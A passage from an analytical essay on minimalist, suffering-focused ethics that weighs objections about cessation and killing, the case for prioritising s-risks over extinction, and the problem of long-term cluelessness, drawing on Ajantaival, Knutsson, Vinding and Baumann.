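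Like the rollercoaster life, this is a strong objection to offsetting agony, but the middle view avoids it and would also preserve the utopia with the pricked thumb. However, the middle view has its own cessation problem. It holds that no amount of pleasure can make up for unbearable agony, so a world with one episode of such agony is worse than an empty world, however joyful everyone else is. Its defenders would have to prefer the painless end of any world remotely like ours, which puts them much closer to minimalists than to ordinary offsetters on this point.

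Ajantaival then argues that every experientialist and consequentialist view sometimes favours cessation. In a case he adapts from Pearce, the future joys and sufferings of a world balance exactly. One more pinprick takes the total below zero, so an offsetter should prefer the world to end. In another case, people have great knowledge, achievements and relationships but feel neither pleasure nor pain. On any experientialist view, it would be better for all of them to die painlessly than for one of them to feel a pinprick.

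These cases are good objections to caring only about experience. They do less to show that minimalists and offsetters are on an equal footing, because offsetters favour cessation far less often. Knutsson objects to such comparisons because "fewer" scenarios has no clear meaning until someone says how to count them. But counting is unnecessary when the alternative is an empty world. The simple offsetting view, *W* = *g* − *b*, favours ending a world when *W* is negative. Since *g* is never negative, *b* must then be positive, so the minimalist favours ending that world too. When *b* is positive but *g* is larger, only the minimalist favours ending it. An exact balance of joy and suffering would be very unlikely, whereas almost any world with people in it contains at least one slight pain.

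### Does minimalism recommend killing?

Because no cessation button exists, critics usually ask about killing instead. According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the world destruction argument in 1955 against his own view that goods cannot make up for some evils. R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958, aimed at negative utilitarianism. It says that negative utilitarianism implies that someone who could painlessly kill everyone would be right to do so.

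Ord also argues that for a negative utilitarian it would be good, other things equal, if one's mother died. He thinks her family's grief would probably not change this, because she would otherwise suffer griefs of her own, and her later death would cause about as much grief. On the same view, he claims, the best healthcare system would be the one that saved the fewest lives, so governments should copy North Korea instead of France or Germany.

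Knutsson (2016) complained that Ord makes such strong claims without caveats or references to published replies. In his critique, Vinding answers them one by one. On healthcare, he says a negative utilitarian would do better to copy Belgium and the Netherlands, which allow a wide range of pain-relieving drugs and voluntary euthanasia. He is clearly right, since a collapsed health system leaves many people in agony. On murder, he replies that the victim may suffer more from the attack than she would have by living, that her life may help many others, and that her death could at most be "less bad" than survival, never good. He adds that classical utilitarianism has the same implication for anyone whose future holds more suffering than happiness.

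Saying "less bad" instead of "good" doesn't change how the outcomes rank. Suppose someone kills a healthy child painlessly in her sleep. Epicurus thought that death is nothing to us, which would make the child's death neither good nor bad for her. Experientialist minimalism implies that she is better off dead, because a longer life would have included some suffering. A minimalist can condemn the killer for the parents' grief, for the fear that follows and for the loss of everything the child would have done for others, but not for any harm to the child's own wellbeing. A classical utilitarian would have to say this only if the rest of her life would have contained more suffering than happiness.

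### Which answers hold in principle

Ajantaival (2023), in *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, points out that people can combine minimalism with many theories of right action. Four of his answers matter most here:

| Answer | Reason not to kill | Depends on the facts? | Fits Ajantaival's own view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | A kind and honest person would not do it | No | No |
| Duties and rights | It breaks a duty or violates a right | No | No |
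| Extra-experiential harms | Premature death and ruined plans are bad in themselves | Yes | No |
| Multi-level consequentialism | Following a firm rule against killing leads to less suffering | Yes | Yes |

The appeals to virtue and duty are good defences of minimalism in general. Only about a fifth of the philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey favoured consequentialism exclusively, so most minimalists could probably accept some independent reason not to kill. But a duty to do no harm is not enough on an experientialist view, because a painless death doesn't harm the victim. The duty has to forbid killing itself, or killing without consent. A minimalist who thinks kindness means only reducing suffering might also come to see painless killing as an act of mercy.

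Counting death as a harm does not guarantee that a minimalist view will oppose killing everyone. Suppose that each premature death adds 1,000 units of bad, and that each person in later generations would have frustrated wishes worth 10 units. If the population stays the same size, the frustrations of a hundred future generations are as bad as killing everyone now, and over any longer future they are worse. A minimalist consequentialist can avoid this result by treating killing as worse than any amount of frustration. But killing everyone now would also prevent all later murders, so the answer would still depend on how many people would be killed in each case.

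Ajantaival himself relies entirely on multi-level consequentialism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but that people should not usually try to calculate them. They should follow rules that have worked well, and calculate only in the rare cases where the rules conflict, give no guidance or might lead to a very bad result. He also recommends giving a lot of weight to other ethical traditions when they agree that something is wrong, as they do about murder.

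He then defends "pragmatically absolute" nonviolence, which he compares to *ahimsa*, the Jain and Buddhist principle of not hurting any sentient being. The aim is to reduce suffering over all of time, and someone who focuses on reaching a final state without suffering may cause far more of it along the way. If a small group tried to shut down all factory farms by force, for example, it would almost certainly fail and turn more powerful groups against its cause. People also easily persuade themselves that their own case is an exception, so he thinks they should make nonviolence part of their character rather than reconsider it each time. Finally, he argues that a general respect for life makes large-scale conflict, and therefore the worst futures, less likely.

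This is convincing advice for any real person. Someone who believes that killing would reduce suffering is much more likely to be mistaken than to have found a true exception. Ajantaival also claims that minimalists can justify hurting others only to prevent greater hurt, whereas offsetters can justify it for the sake of pleasure too. That is true, but it doesn't address painless killing, which hurts nobody directly.

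Knutsson, who is sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, explains why this kind of answer fails in principle. Even with a rule of thumb against killing, killing can still be the right act in a particular case. The best rules may also differ from person to person, and it might be best for a president or dictator to be willing to kill everyone in special circumstances. And if people should calculate when the stakes are unusually high, they should clearly do so when everyone's life is at stake. "Pragmatically absolute" therefore means absolute only as long as the facts are roughly as Ajantaival believes.

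Knutsson mainly argues that classical utilitarianism has the same weakness. It implies that it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with beings who would be slightly happier in total, even if the first population lived in a paradise without suffering. Dale Jamieson discussed a version of this replacement argument in 1984, but philosophers have barely mentioned it since, while they continue to cite the world destruction argument against negative utilitarians. Replacement is also not obviously less realistic than simple extinction. Knutsson notes that artificial general intelligence, one of the more feasible ways to kill everyone, might go on to create many more sentient beings.

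In some of these cases, killing everyone would increase both happiness and suffering, so classical utilitarians should approve and negative utilitarians should not. Knutsson thinks killing for the sake of extra happiness is worse than killing to prevent suffering, as in euthanasia or when a police officer shoots an attacker, and many people would agree. He is right that a classical utilitarian cannot reject minimalism simply because it would sometimes permit killing everyone.

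Still, a classical utilitarian has a direct reason not to kill someone who is likely to have a happy future, namely everything that person would lose, as well as the indirect reasons Ajantaival gives. An experientialist minimalist has only the indirect reasons against any painless killing, not just in far-fetched cases about replacing humanity. These reasons are usually very strong, but they depend on how the person's survival would affect others.

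## What the view implies for the long-term future

Ajantaival aims to reduce suffering over all of time rather than to reach a final state without it. This aim underlies both his defence of nonviolence and his advice on the long-term future. Because the future is uncertain, he weights the suffering in each possible outcome by its probability and seeks to minimise the expected total.

Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of removing the last 1,000 units of suffering on Earth, but also raises the chance of a 1,000,000-unit catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In expectation it prevents 100 units of suffering and adds 1,000, so a minimalist should reject it. Someone whose goal is a world without suffering might accept it, because it offers a chance of reaching that goal.

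Ajantaival connects this mistake to "proportion dominance", the tendency to care about what share of a problem one solves. He cites a 2006 study by Bartels in which people preferred helping 225 out of 300 lives to helping 230 out of 920, although most agreed on reflection that one should help the larger number. Slightly reducing the risk that suffering spreads beyond Earth might prevent far more suffering than ending all suffering on Earth, even though the latter sounds like a complete solution.

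A consequentialist should reason this way, but the verdict then depends entirely on the estimates. If the plan raised the risk of catastrophe by less than 0.01 percentage points, a minimalist should go ahead. Nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of something that has never happened.

### Why s-risks come first

Ajantaival is most concerned about s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering. Tobias Baumann, who has written a book about s-risks, describes them as events that would cause suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". He distinguishes suffering that agents inflict deliberately, as a sadistic dictator might, from suffering that is a by-product of other goals, as in factory farming. He also includes suffering that arises without any agent, as among wild animals.

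Ajantaival adopts four claims that Baumann made in *S-risks* (2017): s-risks are not extremely unlikely, they outweigh present-day suffering in expectation, they are neglected, and people can reduce them.

One argument for the first claim, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, is that there are many separate routes to an s-risk. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give almost a 10% chance that at least one led to disaster. But the routes are probably not independent. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, argues that the worst risks arise when dangers such as conflict, malevolent leaders and powerful technology coincide. If bad outcomes tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than if the routes were independent.

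The history of factory farming provides better support, because it shows that people can cause suffering on a huge scale without wanting anyone to suffer. With new technology, people might repeat this with many more animals, or with artificial minds. Still, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

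The second claim relies on scale. If a possible future contained a million times as much suffering as the world does today, a 1 in 100,000 chance of it would amount, in expectation, to ten times today's suffering. Space settlement could make future populations vastly larger. Knutsson (2025) adds in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that future beings may be able to suffer more intensely than anyone can now. This covers only the size of the problem, and a donor also needs to know how much difference a donation would make.

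That depends on the last two claims, which are in some tension. Few people work on s-risks under that name, so an extra researcher might accomplish a lot. But many of the measures Baumann (2021) recommends in *How can we reduce s-risks?* are less neglected. He wants to reduce political polarisation through, for example, voting reform, public service broadcasting and citizens' assemblies, which many people already work on for other reasons.

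Baumann's more neglected proposals are also more speculative. One is to give future agents, especially advanced AI systems, a "surrogate goal" that nobody originally cared about, in the hope that anyone making threats would target it instead of something that matters. He admits that the best measures may be quite different from the ones he lists. The claim that people can reduce s-risks is therefore the weakest of the four.

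Minimalism alone does not make s-risks a priority. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, says that prioritizing them also requires focusing on the long-term future and believing that preventing the worst outcomes is the most effective way to reduce expected suffering. A minimalist could reject either and work on factory farming or chronic pain instead.

### Why extinction is not the goal

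If humanity died out, it could not cause an s-risk. Ajantaival nevertheless gives several reasons, besides his commitment to nonviolence, why minimalists should not treat extinction as a goal.

One reason not to try to bring about an empty world is that most people would strongly object, and making enemies of them could lead to conflict, a major risk factor for s-risks. Ajantaival quotes an anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* from 2015, according to which the difference between no future and a decent one is much smaller than the difference between a decent future and an awful one. Suppose these futures contain 0, 1 and 1,000 units of suffering. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the awful future to the decent one reduces expected suffering by almost 10 units, while shifting one point from the decent future to no future reduces it by 0.01.

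This is a good reason to work with other people on preventing the worst outcomes. But extinction would rule out the awful future as well as the decent one, so this reason does not show that survival involves less suffering than extinction. The objection to pursuing extinction has to rest on the conflict it would provoke and on doubts about whether it would reduce suffering at all.

Ajantaival takes several of these doubts from Knutsson. If only humans died out, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place, with nobody to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died out, it could evolve again and eventually produce another spacefaring species. But human settlers might spread wildlife to other planets, so human survival could also increase wild animal suffering. Ajantaival suggests that the best response may be to persuade future decision-makers not to spread wildlife.

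Other civilisations complicate the comparison further. If humans don't use the resources of the reachable universe, another civilisation might, and it could cause more or less suffering than humans would. Ajantaival adds that a humanity able and willing to end all suffering on Earth might also be able to prevent extreme suffering elsewhere, which would be a reason for it to continue existing.

These arguments show that nobody knows whether human extinction would reduce suffering overall. That uncertainty is a convincing reason not to make extinction a goal, since an attempt to cause it would be extremely harmful and would turn almost everyone against the people responsible. It is a much weaker reason to prevent extinction, because the benefits of survival are just as uncertain.

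### Agreement and disagreement with other longtermists

Longtermists think we should focus on improving the long-term future, and many count future happiness as a good. Ajantaival emphasises how much minimalists have in common with them. He borrows an analogy from the video channel Rational Animations, which compares preventing extinction to buying more lottery tickets when some of the possible results are terrible. Reducing s-risks improves the tickets we already have, which everyone should welcome.

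A simple model shows how far this agreement goes. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If it survives, there is a 99% chance of a happy future without suffering and a 1% chance of a future with 1,000 units of suffering and no happiness. Extinction counts as zero. A cautious offsetter values the happy future at +100, an optimistic offsetter at +100,000, and a minimalist at zero.

| Change | Cautious offsetter | Optimistic offsetter | Minimalist |
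|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival rises from 80% to 81% | +0.89 | +990 | −0.1 |
| Chance of a terrible future, given survival, falls from 1% to 0.5% | +4.4 | +404 | +4 |

All three welcome the second change, but the optimist prefers the first. The *Beginner's guide* likewise says that the low probability of the worst s-risks makes reducing them less valuable to people who expect civilisation's future to be very good. People who agree that the worst outcomes are bad can still disagree about how much money or effort to spend on preventing them.

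The optimist's confidence may be unwarranted. In *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), Kruus argues that we appear to be largely or completely ignorant of whether the long-term future has positive or negative value on balance. He finds that under a strong form of this ignorance, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than funding certain global health charities. This finding could bring some longtermists closer to Ajantaival's priorities, but it gives them no reason to stop counting happiness as a good.

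Minimalists and optimistic offsetters disagree most sharply about large-scale space settlement. The offsetters see it as making room for an enormous number of happy lives, but minimalists think those lives have no value apart from any suffering they prevent. Knutsson regards the ability to create vast numbers of new beings as a basic risk factor for s-risks.

Knutsson also offers an argument that does not assume minimalism. He thinks it is especially hard to justify exposing people to a risk of great harm, without their consent, for a "pure benefit", meaning one that reduces nothing bad. It can be right to drive a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, even though this endangers pedestrians, but it would be wrong to do so just to make someone's pleasure more intense. Settling space to create happy lives resembles the second case, and the victims of a terrible future would probably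 not be the people who would have enjoyed a good one.

This is a serious objection to settling space for the sake of happy lives, but a weaker one to preventing extinction. Deflecting an asteroid, for instance, would save everyone now alive. Knutsson accepts that billions of involuntary deaths would be billions of personal disasters, and that we should treat them like any other mass death. But he concludes that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Human-caused s-risks are possible only if humans survive, so this condition seems to count against deflecting the asteroid. Ajantaival's own view makes deflecting it even harder to justify, because it doesn't count a painless death as bad for the person who dies.

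### Turning risk factors into positive aims

In his 2025 essay, Ajantaival discusses four obstacles to reducing s-risks. People associate the aim with a narrow set of ethical views. They think it competes with other aims, such as preventing extinction or helping those who suffer now. It does not motivate them, because it is abstract and endless, and success may have no visible result. Even those who accept the aim often don't know how to pursue it.

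Ajantaival proposes pursuing more tangible goals, which he calls proxies, that stand in for the reduction of s-risks. He begins with risk factors, using an analogy from Baumann. Doctors can recommend exercise and a good diet without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. Similarly, society may be able to guard against many different s-risks by limiting conflict, sadism among powerful people, and incentives to ignore harm. Because these risk factors make one another worse, Ajantaival thinks it is better to keep them all fairly low than to eliminate any one of them.

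He then turns the risk factors into their opposites, since people generally find it easier to build something than to keep preventing something. He names five general proxies:

- **Building a movement.** More people, knowledge and resources would put later generations in a better position to prevent s-risks.
- **Promoting concern for suffering.** Society would spend more on relieving it, and would be less likely to overlook the suffering of animals or future beings.
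- **Promoting cooperation.** Groups that can compromise are less likely to end up in destructive conflicts.
- **Making AI safer in the worst cases.** Developers could design training environments and other safeguards that discourage extremely harmful behaviour, particularly when conflicts escalate.
- **Guarding against malevolence.** Institutions could limit the damage done by sadistic, psychopathic or vengeful people.

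Ajantaival restates these in broader terms, such as "optimally inclusive moral concern" and better reasoning by institutions, so that people with other priorities can support them. He also lists thirteen personal aims for people who do this work, including enough sleep, self-compassion, patience, and willingness to support other people's projects. His reasoning is that someone who burns out will not prevent much suffering.

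The essay is helpful on motivation, and its advice would probably make many altruists more effective. Its arguments for the general proxies are much less developed. Ajantaival mostly gives each proxy a sentence and refers readers to other work. He acknowledges that there is no consensus on which proxies are most promising.

### Do these aims favour any particular action?

Ajantaival suggests that the most basic reason to use proxies is that people can measure them, but he doesn't say how to measure any of the five. Two governments could both endorse cooperation and still disagree about whether to sign a treaty, impose sanctions or send weapons to an ally.

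Knutsson is more specific and recommends helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that make them more resilient and better able to defend themselves. This would relieve suffering now and might deter later aggressors. But it could also prolong or escalate a war, and escalating conflict is one of the dangers on Ajantaival's list. The proxies provide no way to judge which effect is larger in each case.

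The close match between reducing s-risks and what most people already want may also look suspiciously convenient. Baumann says that it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if work aimed at helping animals in the short term were also ideal for reducing s-risks. Some overlap is unsurprising, though, because war, cruelty and indifference have always caused suffering and would presumably cause it on a larger scale too. Ajantaival also selects aims partly because they are popular, since he thinks progress requires broad support. He may therefore overlook unpopular measures that would do more to reduce s-risks.

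A popular aim can also be harmful by minimalist standards. Suppose that, in the model above, a peace treaty raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81% and lowers the chance of a terrible future, given survival, from 1% to 0.99%. Both offsetters should support the treaty, but the minimalist should oppose it because expected suffering rises from 8 units to about 8.02. Real treaties may reduce the risk of a terrible future by much more, but a minimalist cannot assume that making the world safer always reduces expected suffering.

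### Can anyone know the long-run effects?

A more general objection is that we are clueless about the long term. The basic argument, given in *The Cluelessness Objection* on Utilitarianism.net, is that the long-term consequences of our actions matter far more in total than the short-term ones, and we generally cannot predict them, so we generally cannot predict the overall consequences. The natural reply, that we only need to estimate expected value, doesn't help if the probabilities are little more than guesses, as they are for most effects on s-risks.

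Ajantaival says we should keep trying because reducing s-risks could be the best thing we ever do. He adds that increasing them could be the worst, so the size of the stakes doesn't help us choose between actions. He therefore relies on two other replies. The first, from Vinding, is that people find good strategies in games, business and politics even when they cannot predict the outcome. This is true, but chess players learn which strategies work from the results of many past games, and nobody has seen how a civilisation's long-term future turns out.

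The other reply is that we can try to avoid foreseeable events, such as the rise of a permanent dictatorship, that would lock in the conditions for large-scale suffering, and to leave our successors with more knowledge and resources. This is more promising because it requires less prediction. Ajantaival takes it from Anthony DiGiovanni's 2023 *Beginner's guide*. By 2025, however, DiGiovanni was making arguments about cluelessness that, if they hold up, undermine our reason to work on the causes that effective altruists favour.

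In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* and an earlier essay, Vinding doubts that we are completely clueless but asks what would follow if we were. In the earlier essay, he imagines someone who gives 95% of their credence to a consequentialism that counts all effects, and 5% to one that counts only effects we can realistically assess. If the first view recommends nothing, this person can act on the second, however little credence they give it.

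It is hard to say how far ahead an action's effects can be assessed, and the answer can change what the view recommends. Vaccinating wild foxes would spare them a painful disease this year, but over twenty years it might mean more foxes, more hunger and more frightened rabbits. The view would favour vaccination over a short horizon but might oppose it over a longer one, and Vinding leaves open which horizon is right.

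His later essay appeals to virtue, arguing that a compassionate general would stop his soldiers from torturing people if he could, whatever the effects in a thousand years. Vinding adds that it is more virtuous to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10, so virtue can also be a reason to help effectively.

Both essays make a good case that cluelessness would not excuse indifference to suffering. Their support for s-risk reduction is weaker, because someone who can act only on effects they can assess has a much clearer reason to help the chickens than to influence the settlement of space. Ajantaival would also have difficulty using Vinding's appeal to virtue. Ajantaival too recommends cultivating virtues as a response to uncertainty, but as a consequentialist he values them for their effects. If nobody can tell what reduces suffering in the long run, nobody knows whether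 virtue does. To use Vinding's appeal, he would need to accept that something besides consequences can make an act right.
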